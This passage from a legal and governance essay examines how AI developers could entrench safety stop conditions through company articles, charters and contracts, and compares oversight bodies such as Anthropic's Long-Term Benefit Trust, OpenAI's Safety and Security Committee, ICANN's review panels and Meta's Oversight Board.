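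In autumn 2026, OpenAI came close to a rule that frontier training may not continue without a safety case. In September it argued that nobody should pursue fully autonomous AI self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, as well as a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and then to release. But OpenAI still judges the evidence itself, and it says only that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

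The table sets the candidates against the four criteria. The entries are judgements, and several depend on the rewording suggested above.

| Candidate | Stays right | Outsiders can check | Company can keep it alone | Framework needs it | Already loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute stop condition | Yes, if it names no tests | Partly | Only for short pauses | Yes | Yes, by Anthropic; OpenAI has an exception |
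| Lead-dependent stop condition | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, through its threshold |
| Reciprocal stop condition | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, through its threshold |
| Publication of revisions with reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but applied thinly |
| Access for outside reviewers | Yes, in principle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI; mixed at Anthropic |
| Protection for staff who report breaches | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not directly |
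| Independent reviewing body | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | None exists with power to void |
| Revision clause | Yes, once rewritten | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public purpose | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Arguably, by Anthropic |

### Is a procedural core enough?

The strongest candidates are mostly procedural commitments, which govern how a company makes and explains decisions rather than how much danger it may create. A cautious drafter might conclude that only these should be unamendable, because knowledge about risk changes and rivals are unpredictable, but an outsider can always check whether a company published a report or admitted a reviewer. Anthropic takes a similar view of safeguards, calling specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

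The history of Anthropic's policy gives some support to this approach. GovAI describes the first version as combining a commitment to pause with procedural commitments, such as appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic still has the officer but has dropped the general commitment to pause. Procedural commitments can last longer because they suit changing circumstances, but also because they rarely stop a company from doing what it wants.

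A core made up only of procedures would not limit how dangerous a released model could be. Suppose Anthropic concludes that a new model carries a high risk of catastrophe, but neither of the situations in which Appendix A requires a delay applies. Under version 3.4, the company could admit the risk in a Risk Report, argue that the benefits justify it, share the report with the board and the Trust, publish an outside reviewer's objections, and release the model. Publicity might make the company hesitate, but the release would comply with its procedures.

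A stronger procedural rule would bar a company from continuing training past a dangerous threshold until an outside body accepts its safety case. The body could stop the company by refusing, and it could change its standards as evidence improves. But it would also decide how much danger is acceptable, and a weak body might accept almost anything.

A drafter could limit this risk by adding one substantive rule barring the company from releasing a model whose risks it has itself assessed as unacceptable. Anthropic might resist even this if a rival were about to release a similar model. The company could also get around the rule by softening its assessment, so the rule would work only if reviewers had protected access to the underlying evidence and could compare it with the published conclusion.

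## What company law allows a company to entrench

A safety framework ranks low among a developer's documents because the board can change it by resolution. The board's powers come from a higher document, called the articles of association in the UK and the certificate of incorporation, or charter, in the US state of Delaware, where Anthropic, OpenAI and most large American companies are incorporated. Directors must follow this document and normally cannot change it without a shareholder vote.

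If a company moved a stop condition from its framework into its articles, the board could no longer delete it alone. The company would have to file any new text on a public register, a director who ignored the condition would breach a legal duty, and a shareholder could ask a court to forbid the breach in advance. But the shareholders would then control the condition and may prefer a weaker one, so the articles would have to bind them too.

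### Entrenched articles in the United Kingdom

Under section 21 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, shareholders can amend the articles by special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast. Judges once held that no company could give up this power. In *Walker v London Tramways* (1879), Sir George Jessel refused to enforce an article that declared another article unalterable, and a later judge ignored one that required a four-fifths majority. Jaffey criticises these rulings in *Restraining the Exercise of Corporate Statutory Powers* because the judges never asked what the power was for. He thinks Parliament probably wanted to make change possible, and had no reason to stop shareholders from agreeing to make it harder.

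Companies got round the rulings by putting the provisions they wanted to protect in the memorandum, a separate founding document, and declaring them unalterable, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006). Section 22 of the 2006 Act replaced this practice. It lets a company's articles set conditions for changing a particular provision that are "more restrictive" than a special resolution. These could include a 90% majority or a year's delay between two votes. The wording also seems wide enough to let a company require an outsider's consent, and *Entrenchment Provisions in Articles of Association*, by the law firm Myerson, gives third-party consent as an example.

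Under section 22(3) of the *Companies Act 2006*, even an entrenched article can still be changed if all the members (the shareholders, in most companies) agree, or if a court or other authority with power to alter the articles orders it. A company formed under the Act therefore cannot have an eternity clause.

The first exception matters more when a company has few shareholders. A listed company will almost never get all its shareholders to agree. In a wholly owned subsidiary, "all the members" means the parent company, which can remove an entrenched article at any time. DeepMind Technologies, the British company behind Google DeepMind, would be in this position because Alphabet ultimately owns it. Legislation can disapply the exception for a particular company, as a 2020 order did for the Scottish National Investment Bank, which the Scottish government owns.

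### Is section 22(2) in force?

Section 22(2) contains a further rule that a company may entrench a provision only when it is formed or with the agreement of all its members. If that rule applied, a single shareholder could prevent an established developer from entrenching a stop condition.

It does not appear to apply. The *Companies Act 2006 (Commencement No. 8, Transitional Provisions and Savings) Order 2008* would have brought the whole of section 22 into force on 1 October 2009. The government amended the order before that date, and the amended text, in Better Regulation's *Provisions of the Companies Act 2006 coming into force*, lists only subsections (1), (3) and (4). The official copy of the Act, updated to 1 March 2025, still marks section 22 as partly in force.

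The government had hesitated over class rights, the special rights attached to one kind of share. A company already needs the holders' consent to change many of these rights. If that counted as entrenchment, a company might need unanimous agreement to create an ordinary class of preference shares. BVCA (2012), the trade body for British private equity, warned the Cabinet Office of considerable costs if the subsection took effect as drafted, but admitted that it was unclear about the section's status. Myerson still describes the unanimity rule as a requirement.

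So a 75% vote is probably enough to entrench an article against a later 75% vote. A cautious developer would still entrench its stop condition at formation, or while it has few enough shareholders for all of them to sign, in case the government brings the subsection into force.

Under sections 23 and 24, a company must tell the registrar of companies when it adds or removes an entrenching provision. Whenever it amends articles that contain one, it must also certify that the amendment complied with them. Companies House's form for this, *Statement of compliance where amendment of articles restricted* (2026), needs one signature, usually from a director or the company secretary. Anyone who searches the register can see that special rules apply, but the company certifies its own compliance, so someone else has to notice a false statement and go to court.

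### What the courts add

UK judges review the content of amendments to a company's articles, but they do so to protect the company rather than the public. In *Allen v Gold Reefs of West Africa* (1900), shareholders changed the articles so that the company could recover a debt from a dead shareholder's fully paid shares, a change that affected only his estate. The Court of Appeal upheld it because it helped the company collect its money, but held that a majority must always act "bona fide for the benefit of the company as a whole".

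Later judges made this test easy to pass. Lord Hoffmann set out the modern version in the Privy Council's *Citco Banking Corporation N.V. v. Pusser's Ltd & Anor* (2007), an appeal from the British Virgin Islands. The court asks whether reasonable shareholders could think the change benefits the company, and the challenger has to prove that they could not. Pusser's had given its chairman shares carrying 10 million votes, when all its other shares and warrants carried about 1.7 million. He had told shareholders that investors and banks wanted him in firm control, and the Privy Council let the change stand.

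A shareholder who challenged the deletion of a stop condition would probably lose under this test. If a rival were about to release a similar model, reasonable investors could easily believe that the company would do better without the condition. The same leniency would help a developer that wanted to add a stop condition, since reasonable investors could also believe that a reputation for caution is worth some delay.

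Two decisions of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, show how shareholders can protect an arrangement in other ways. *Bushell v Faith* (1970) concerned a family company. A statute let a simple majority remove any director, whatever the company's articles said. The articles tripled a director's votes on any resolution to remove that director, so, as *Shareholders v. Directors* (2016) recounts, a man with a third of the shares outvoted everyone else. Lord Reid thought the article was "obviously designed to evade" the statute but reluctantly joined the majority in upholding it, according to the passage quoted in legalguide.ie's *Termination of Office*. Parliament had fixed the majority needed but left companies free to decide how many votes each share carried.

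The same device can protect a stop condition. If the ordinary shares carry *N* votes in total, a special share with more than *N*/3 votes can defeat any special resolution, because the ordinary shares then carry less than 75% of all votes. The special share needs those votes only when the resolution concerns the stop condition. Jaffey notes that one Court of Appeal judge in *Bushell* remarked that an article forbidding any change without the consent of "X" would be ineffective. Section 22 has probably superseded that remark, but a drafter who gives X a share with enough votes does not have to rely on section 22.

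In *Russell v Northern Bank* (1992), the owners of a brick company had agreed with each other, and with the company, that it would issue no new shares unless they all consented. The House of Lords held that the company could not promise to give up its statutory power to increase its capital, but that the shareholders could make binding promises to each other about how they would vote. A developer's founders and early investors could likewise promise each other to vote against deleting a stop condition. The promise would not bind later buyers of their shares unless they signed it too, so such an agreement is of little use once the shares trade on a stock exchange.

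A company can also make a separate contract with an outsider that depends on its articles staying as they are. If the shareholders then change the articles, the change is normally valid, and the outsider's remedy is compensation.

### When a UK regulator must consent

Some UK organisations are required by statute to get a regulator's consent before changing certain provisions, even if every member agrees to the change. Parliament created the community interest company in 2004 for businesses that serve a community. Its articles must contain an asset lock, which stops the company from transferring assets for less than they are worth, except to another body with a similar lock or for the community's benefit. The members cannot vote to remove the lock. A change to the company's objects, the purposes for which it exists, takes effect only if a public official, the Regulator of Community Interest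 Companies, approves it. The company also cannot become an ordinary business, though it can dissolve or become a charity.

In England and Wales, a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's prior written consent for "regulated alterations", which are changes to its purposes, to what happens to its property if it closes, and to the benefits its directors or members may receive. An alteration made without consent is ineffective. Since March 2024, when a charity wants to change its purposes, the Commission has had to consider the original purposes, whether the new ones are reasonably similar, and whether they suit present conditions. Treaty law has a similar object and purpose test, but it mostly lacks an independent body with the power to refuse a change.

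Neither a community interest company nor a charity would suit a large AI developer. Community interest companies limited by shares can generally pay out no more than 35% of their distributable profits as dividends, which would deter most of the investors who pay for data centres. A charity can serve only charitable purposes. The two regulators also have expertise in community benefit and charity law, not in biological weapons. But Parliament could use the same mechanism for developers by providing that a change to a registered stop condition has no effect until a specialist regulator approves it. A charity, whose own purposes the Charity Commission protects, could also hold a special share in an ordinary company.

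### Charter amendments in Delaware

Delaware law gives directors more control over amendments than UK law does. Under section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, shareholders cannot amend the charter unless the board first proposes the change. Holders of a majority of all outstanding voting shares must then approve it. If the amendment would harm the rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately. A 2023 reform relaxed the voting requirements for some share splits and changes in the number of authorised shares, but not for changes to a safety commitment.

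Section 102(b)(4) lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does, whether from the shareholders as a whole, from one class or from the directors. Under Section 242(b)(4), shareholders can remove that requirement only by the same larger vote. Delaware's statute thus rules out the two-step repeal that German constitutional lawyers argue over. If a charter requires 90% of the votes to delete a stop condition, a bare majority cannot delete the 90% rule first and then the stop condition. But Delaware judges enforce a supermajority requirement only if it is clear and unambiguous.

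Drafters most easily overlook mergers. When one company merges into another, the surviving company can have a different charter without anyone amending the old one. In 1989 preferred shareholders in Warner Communications lost their claim to a class vote on a merger because their charter clause did not cover changes made by merger. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), another group won because their clause included the words "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Since 2022 a majority of the shares has also normally been enough to convert a Delaware corporation into a company under another state's or country's law, which used to require every shareholder's agreement. The voting requirement for amending a stop condition should therefore also apply to mergers, conversions and sales of the business.

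Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's operating company. This is a Delaware form for companies that pursue both profit and a stated public benefit. Directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter. Until July 2020, removing the public benefit from the charter required a vote of two thirds of the outstanding shares. The legislature repealed that rule, along with the special vote required to become a public benefit corporation, mainly to make the form more attractive. A simple majority can now approve either change, unless the charter requires more.

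The public benefit corporation form therefore protects a company's mission less than its name suggests. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. A person harmed by a dangerous model has no claim under this duty. A stop condition in the charter would be much more specific than the duty, and a developer can write one without becoming a public benefit corporation.

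### Contracts that bind a Delaware board

Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute puts the board in charge of the company's business, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore take a decision away from the board. The litigation over Moelis & Company, an investment bank, was about whether a contract can do the same.

When Moelis & Company went public in 2014, the bank signed an agreement that required its founder, Ken Moelis, to approve most major decisions in advance. He also had 96.8% of the votes through a separate class of shares, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). A pension fund bought shares that November and sued in March 2023. It argued that the agreement violated section 141(a) by interfering with the board's management of the company, according to DLA Piper's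 *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026). Delaware's Court of Chancery agreed in February 2024 and held much of the agreement invalid.

Many companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. The new section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a corporation make such contracts with current or prospective shareholders in return for at least the minimum consideration its board sets. The corporation can promise not to take certain actions, or to take them only with the approval of a named person or body. According to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*, the terms must be ones the company could lawfully have put in its charter. The section covers older contracts but not lawsuits already under way.

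The *Moelis* case therefore continued under the old law. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the fund had sued too late, as Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026) report in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*. Delay counts against a plaintiff if the act is voidable, meaning that it stands until someone successfully challenges it, but not if the act is void, as Potter Anderson's *W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co* explains. To tell the two apart, the court asked whether the company could lawfully have done the same thing another way, according to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*. Moelis could have given its founder similar rights through the charter, so the agreement was at most voidable.

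The court did not decide whether the agreement had been valid, and Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court also avoided the substance of section 122(18). The new section still gives a developer a fairly simple way to restrict its board. The developer could sign a contract with a shareholder agreeing not to release a model above a stated threshold, or weaken that threshold, without an independent body's approval. The body does not have to own shares.

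A board could not cancel that contract by resolution, but the company and the shareholder could agree to cancel it. If the shareholder is the founder or a large investor, the contract is only as secure as that shareholder's interest in safety. A better counterparty would be an organisation whose own rules forbid it to release the company from the contract without the independent body's consent. The most important commitments are still safer in the charter, since a later charter amendment could conflict with the contract and leave the parties arguing over which prevails.

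### Germany: strict companies and lasting foundations

German law makes some organisations' purposes very hard to change, but it leaves large companies little room to design their own protections. The articles of a stock corporation, the *Aktiengesellschaft*, may depart from the Stock Corporation Act only where the Act expressly allows it. Shareholders amend the articles by three quarters of the capital represented at the vote. The articles can set a higher majority, but German lawyers generally hold that they cannot require an outsider's consent. Since December 2023 a company may issue shares with extra votes, but only up to ten votes each, a limit that would have ruled out the fifty-vote shares in the *Citco* case.

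A stop condition would also conflict with the rule that the management board runs the company on its own responsibility. Shareholders can define the company's line of business but cannot direct how the managers conduct it. A stop condition fits best in the list of transactions that need approval from the supervisory board, the separate body that appoints and oversees the managers. Even then, if the supervisory board refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders to override it by a three-quarters vote. Owners of a private limited company (*GmbH*) are much freer to write their own rules.

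The rules differ for associations and foundations. Changing an association's purpose requires the consent of every member, including those absent from the meeting, unless its articles set a different rule. A foundation has no members. Under rules in force since July 2023, its governing body can replace the purpose only if the foundation can no longer fulfil it lastingly or endangers the common good, and a state authority must approve the change. Smaller changes are easier, but the founder can restrict or exclude these too when setting up the foundation.

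This makes a foundation the nearest private equivalent of the delegation that Roznai describes. The founder writes the purpose and then steps back, and the people who run the foundation have only the powers that the founder and the law gave them. Foundations can also own large companies. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe set up in 1889, owns the optics company Carl Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. A foundation whose purpose was to prevent dangerous AI releases could hold a controlling stake in a developer, but it would have only a shareholder's powers. If the developer were a German stock corporation, the foundation could not order the developer's managers to stop a release.

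### A stop condition as an entrenched article

Suppose a UK developer with many shareholders wants the firmest protection the law allows. It creates a Guardian, a separate body with technical staff, and issues it one special share that pays no dividend. There is good precedent for such a share. The British government holds one in Rolls-Royce and another in BAE Systems, and neither company can change certain articles, including its limits on foreign ownership, without the government's consent. The developer's new article might read:

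1. The company shall not release a model above the threshold in the Schedule, or transfer it to anyone else, until the Guardian has certified in writing that the required safeguards are in place. The company shall ensure that every company it controls does the same.
2. No change to this article, the Schedule or the rights of the Guardian's share has effect without the Guardian's written consent.
3. On any resolution to make such a change, to wind up the company or to sell its main business, the Guardian's share carries as many votes as all other shares together.

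The Schedule contains the definitions, so the company and the Guardian can update a test together without changing the stop condition. Paragraph 2 also protects itself, because "this article" includes it. The table lists who could still remove or avoid the condition.

| Who | How | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of 75% of the ordinary shares | Special resolution | The Guardian's consent and its votes |
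| All the shareholders | Unanimous agreement under section 22(3) | The Guardian, since it is a shareholder |
| The Guardian | Consents to a change, or certifies weak safeguards | Its own rules and whoever enforces them |
| A court | Order in a shareholder dispute or a restructuring | The Guardian's arguments in court |
| The board | Releases the model in breach of the article | An injunction, if the Guardian acts in time |
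| Staff and investors | Start again in a new company | Their contracts, and the company's ownership of its models |
| An administrator | Sells the models after insolvency | Probably nothing in the article |
| Parliament | Changes the law | Nothing |

The special share matters most in the second row. If the Guardian had a right of consent but no share, the other shareholders could lawfully remove the article without the Guardian's consent if they all agreed. Membership also gives the Guardian a way to enforce the article, because articles are a contract between a company and its members, and outsiders generally cannot sue on them.

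A court could alter the article in two main situations. In the first, a shareholder claims that the Guardian's refusals are unfairly harming its interests. A court that accepts such a claim has wide powers, including the power to change the articles, but an investor who bought shares knowing about the stop condition would have a weak case unless the Guardian had acted in bad faith. The second and greater danger arises when the company is in financial difficulty. Under a restructuring procedure introduced in 2020, a court can approve a plan over the objection of a whole class of creditors or shareholders, and can exclude from the vote a class with no genuine economic interest in the company. Holders of a share that pays no dividend may well be excluded on that ground.

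The Guardian can do only a limited amount about a breach after it has happened. UK company law protects people who deal with a company in good faith, so a customer's contract for access to the model would usually remain binding even if the directors had broken the articles by signing it. If the company published the model for anyone to download, no court could recall the copies. The Guardian would therefore need to know about a release beforehand, so the board would need a new duty to notify it and give it access to the company's test results.

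The easiest lawful way to remove the condition is therefore to get the Guardian's consent. If the developer's board can replace the people who run the Guardian, it can appoint people who will agree to the change.

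## Bodies that could review a safety policy revision

A reviewing body can hold a veto in law and never use it, if the company it reviews picks its members. Appointment is one of six design choices that decide whether such a body can void a revision:

- Who may bring a case. A body that has to wait for the company to ask its opinion will rarely hear the cases that matter most.
- When the review happens. If it comes before the revision takes effect, the old text applies in the meantime. If it comes afterwards, the company may already have released a model under the new text.
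- The standard. The reviewer might ask only whether the company followed its procedure, or whether the revision removes or empties a protected commitment.
- The remedy, which can be a published opinion, a delay, a return to the board or a finding that the revision is invalid.
- Access to information, including the test results that explain why the company wants the change.
- Who appoints, pays and removes the members.

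A weakness in one of these can cancel strength in the others. Portugal's judges might have enforced the country's eternity clause in 1989, but nobody entitled to bring a case did so.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board, rather than over policies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes a share structure in which the Trust holds a single Class T share. That share generally lets the Trust elect and remove the directors who form a majority of the board. It carries no right to profits and no vote on the other questions that go to shareholders.

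The Trust's powers over the Responsible Scaling Policy are weaker. The board consults the Trust about revisions, and the Trust approves the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but it cannot refuse a revision. Directors it elected could still vote down a bad revision, and it could replace directors who had voted for one. Its power over the chief executive is also indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself but can choose directors who can.

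Neither route is dependable. Directors owe their duties to the company and do not have to vote as the trustees would like. Replacing them takes time, and the revision stays in force until a new board reverses it.

The Trust may also have less control over the board than its majority suggests. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten version of a CTV News story, the Trust alone elects three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. This account is second-hand, though thezvi also describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier". Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. If the account is right, the Trust can fill only three seats alone, one short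 of a majority, although the founders cannot fill the fourth seat without the Trust either.

The trustees are fairly independent of the company in other respects. They have no financial stake in it, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that four of the five seats were filled in October 2026 by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees would need technical staff or advisers to settle a dispute over, say, whether a new definition of automated AI research exempts models that the old one covered.

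The outside reviewers the Trust approves have more of that expertise but less power. They comment on Anthropic's risk assessments, and the company decides how to respond. METR could publish its doubts about how Anthropic applied its threshold for automated research, but it could not have ordered the company to restore earlier wording.

### Who can overrule the Trust?

Before Anthropic's shares were listed, a supermajority of its stockholders could amend the Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as one of three ways to amend the arrangement and calls it "a kind of failsafe" for investors. The required majority was to grow over time, as the company's technology became more powerful. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still reporting that a supermajority of investors could end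 the Trust.

That override power was not in the company's charter. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the version in force in early October and found that converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent. loops inferred that the override power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

Anthropic's first confidential draft of its filing to go public had no special share for the founders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added one, called Class F, which belongs to a company owned by the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it. If they cannot reach a majority, its votes are generally split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. If fewer than three founders remain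 for 90 days, a wind-down begins, and Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that the final prospectus allows a further 450 days before Anthropic takes the share back. Other events, including the dissolution of the founders' company, can end the arrangement.

thezvi concluded from the October filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The cover page of the filing does not establish this. Anthropic states there that employees will receive Class E shares, which vote "only on certain limited matters", but it does not name those matters. A joint vote on the Trust's powers could be one of them. Other accounts confirm only that the Trust's position can change. Reuters describes provisions for what happens if the Class T stock ceases to exist, and Libnanews mentions separate conditions for amending its rights, but neither gives the votes required. The claim therefore rests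 on thezvi's reading.

Anthropic's amendment of 2 November added text about AI safety, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, but left the main division of power unchanged. The founders kept their 50.1% and the Trust kept its power over a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

If thezvi is right, the people whose policy the Trust might review can remove the reviewer, provided enough of them agree. Getting that agreement is a substantial hurdle, and perhaps a better one than the old investors' vote. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up some of their financial interest in the outcome. But employees also work for the founders, and few would find it easy to oppose them in a dispute the founders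 called vital to the company.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers but is much less independent of the company. It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose that change on certain terms. The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, who must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions.

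Because the committee can halt a release, it can deal with a bad revision without ruling on it. If OpenAI raised a threshold so that a dangerous model fell just below it, the committee could leave the new threshold in place and still block the model's release.

Revisions go through OpenAI's ordinary decision process, but the board may reverse leadership's decisions. On paper, this is closer to a power to invalidate revisions than anything in Anthropic's policy.

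However, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure took effect. The terms kept the committee's chair off the company's board and gave the Foundation a year to have at least one more director who didn't sit on it. A reviewing body made up mostly of people who run the company may catch a careless revision but is less likely to stop one the company badly wants.

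Nobody outside OpenAI can bring a case to the committee or make it explain why it let a revision pass. The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant governance changes and could sue if the Foundation abandoned its charitable purpose, but edits to the framework do not need their approval. They could also agree to relax the terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, a commentator quoted by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised to see the company ask them to do so.

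### ICANN's Independent Review Process

A private organisation can accept binding outside review of its board, as the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has done. ICANN is a California nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Under its Independent Review Process, a person or organisation harmed by an ICANN decision can ask a panel of arbitrators whether the decision violated ICANN's articles or bylaws.

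*ICM Registry v. ICANN* (2010) was the first case to reach a decision. ICM had applied in 2004 to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN's board voted in June 2005 to negotiate a contract, which implied that ICM had met the criteria for applicants. Governments and religious groups then objected, and in March 2007 the board rejected the application by nine votes to five.

ICANN argued that the three arbitrators should give its board the deference that American courts give to directors' business judgement. The panel disagreed and held that it should compare the board's conduct with the bylaws objectively. By two to one, it then found that the board had decided in 2005 that ICM met the criteria, and that reopening the question broke ICANN's promise to apply its documented policies neutrally and fairly.

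But the panel also held unanimously that its findings were advisory. The bylaws let it "declare" a violation and "recommend" a response, and required the board only to consider the result. ICANN's board could have ignored the decision, but it accepted the main finding and approved a contract for .xxx in March 2011, a little over a year later.

*DotConnectAfrica Trust v. ICANN* (2015) shows why a review body may need to pause a decision before it finishes its review. DotConnectAfrica and a South African registry had both applied to run .africa. ICANN stopped DotConnectAfrica's application in June 2013 on the advice of a committee of governments, and signed a contract with the South African registry while the review was still under way. In May 2014 the panel had to tell ICANN to pause, because a finding in DotConnectAfrica's favour would have had little effect once the other registry was running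 the domain.

This panel also took a different view of its own power, holding that its rulings were binding. ICANN had amended its bylaws in 2013 to call the panels' declarations final, and it required applicants for new domains to give up their right to sue. The arbitrators reasoned that if their rulings were only advice, applicants would have no effective way to hold ICANN to its rules. In July 2015 they found that ICANN had accepted the governments' advice without asking for reasons, and recommended that DotConnectAfrica's application go forward. ICANN complied within days. DotConnectAfrica still lost because it could not show enough support from African governments, and its rival launched .africa in 2017. The panel restored a fair procedure without choosing the winner, and a reviewer of safety frameworks should probably have the same limit.

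In 2016, when the US government gave up its oversight of the domain name system, ICANN settled whether its independent reviews were binding. Its new bylaws describe them as binding arbitration that a court can enforce. Panels still may not replace the board's reasonable judgement with their own where the board is exercising its duties as a board.

The same reform created Fundamental Bylaws, a set of provisions that includes ICANN's mission and the review process. Amending one requires the votes of three quarters of ICANN's directors and the approval of the Empowered Community, a separate legal body through which five groups of internet users, companies and governments act. At least three of the five groups must support the change, and no more than one may object. The rule for amending Fundamental Bylaws is itself a Fundamental Bylaw, which prevents the kind of two-step repeal that is possible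 in Germany.

For an AI developer, the most useful feature of this design is that the community decides whether to accept a change to the core, while the arbitrators decide only whether the board has followed the rules. A panel does not need a theory of constituent power to find that the board skipped a required approval. However, the design depends on organised groups that can give or refuse that approval. ICANN had spent almost two decades working with such groups, but an AI developer's customers, employees and neighbours have no comparable organisation.

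### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Amending the Board's 2019 charter requires the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board's members and a majority of the trustees who manage the Board's money. Meta paid $130 million into the trust at the start and in 2022 promised another $150 million, so it cannot immediately cut off the Board's funding after a decision it dislikes. Meta chose the first trustees, but they cannot remove a Board member over how that member decided a case.

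If the Board decides that Meta should restore a post, Meta must do so unless that would break the law. But the Board can only make recommendations about Meta's policies, and Meta must respond to them publicly.

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had assessed their effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta make such an assessment. The new policies stayed in force throughout. The Board was independent and well funded, and Meta could not amend the Board's charter alone, but the Board had no power to suspend the changes.

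Meta also controlled much of what the Board knew. In 2021 the Board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave prominent users extra protection from having their posts removed. The Board learned how large the system was after a whistleblower gave documents to the press.

Meta entrenched the Oversight Board, which reviews its rules, but kept the power to revise those rules on its own. A developer that copied this model would therefore need, above all, to limit that power.

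| Body | Who can start a review | Timing | Standard | Strongest remedy | Information | Appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board must consult it | Before | None stated | Replacing directors | Consultation, and notice of some major actions | Trustees elect successors |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | Anthropic or the Trust | After a Risk Report | Quality of the risk assessment | Public comment | The report, sometimes in parts | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
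| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee | Before or after | Safety and OpenAI's mission | Halting a release | Can demand reports | The Foundation's board |
| ICANN's review panels | Anyone materially harmed | Usually after | Articles and bylaws | Binding decision | Evidence from both sides | Independent arbitrators |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Users or Meta | Usually after | Meta's rules and values, human rights | Binding on posts, advisory on policy | Mostly what Meta supplies | Trustees, whom Meta first chose |

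### May the new evaluators and auditors refuse a revision?

Several outside checks on AI developers appeared or gained support in 2026. They would give outsiders better information, but none includes the power to reject a revision.

In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators might learn of a planned revision weeks before the public does, and could see the test results behind it. That would solve much of the Oversight Board's information problem with Meta. But evaluators can only report their objections, and the company can end the voluntary arrangement. thezvi reads Anthropic's filing as a sign that the company will accept evaluators on its own but expects its other proposals for slowing AI development to apply across the industry.

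The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor can refuse to give a company a clean report, which may embarrass the company or worry its investors, but the refusal does not undo a revision to the company's safety policy.

Lawmakers in Illinois and California have also turned to outside audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, makes developers disclose how they use outside evaluators but doesn't require an audit. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a mandatory audit, which is stronger than a voluntary one because the developer cannot cancel it. But an auditor who checks compliance uses the framework in force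 at the time, so a developer can pass by first deleting any commitment it expects to fail. Having the auditor compare each new framework with a fixed earlier version would expose such deletions but not stop them.

### The least machinery for a binding finding

For a finding of invalidity to bind a company, some legal document that ranks above the safety framework has to give the finding that effect. A charter clause is the simplest such document for a Delaware company. Delaware law allows a charter provision to depend on a decision by an outside person or body, so the charter can refer to a reviewer's finding. The clause could be short:

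1. The company shall send the reviewer every proposed revision of its safety framework, with all changes marked and a reason for each.
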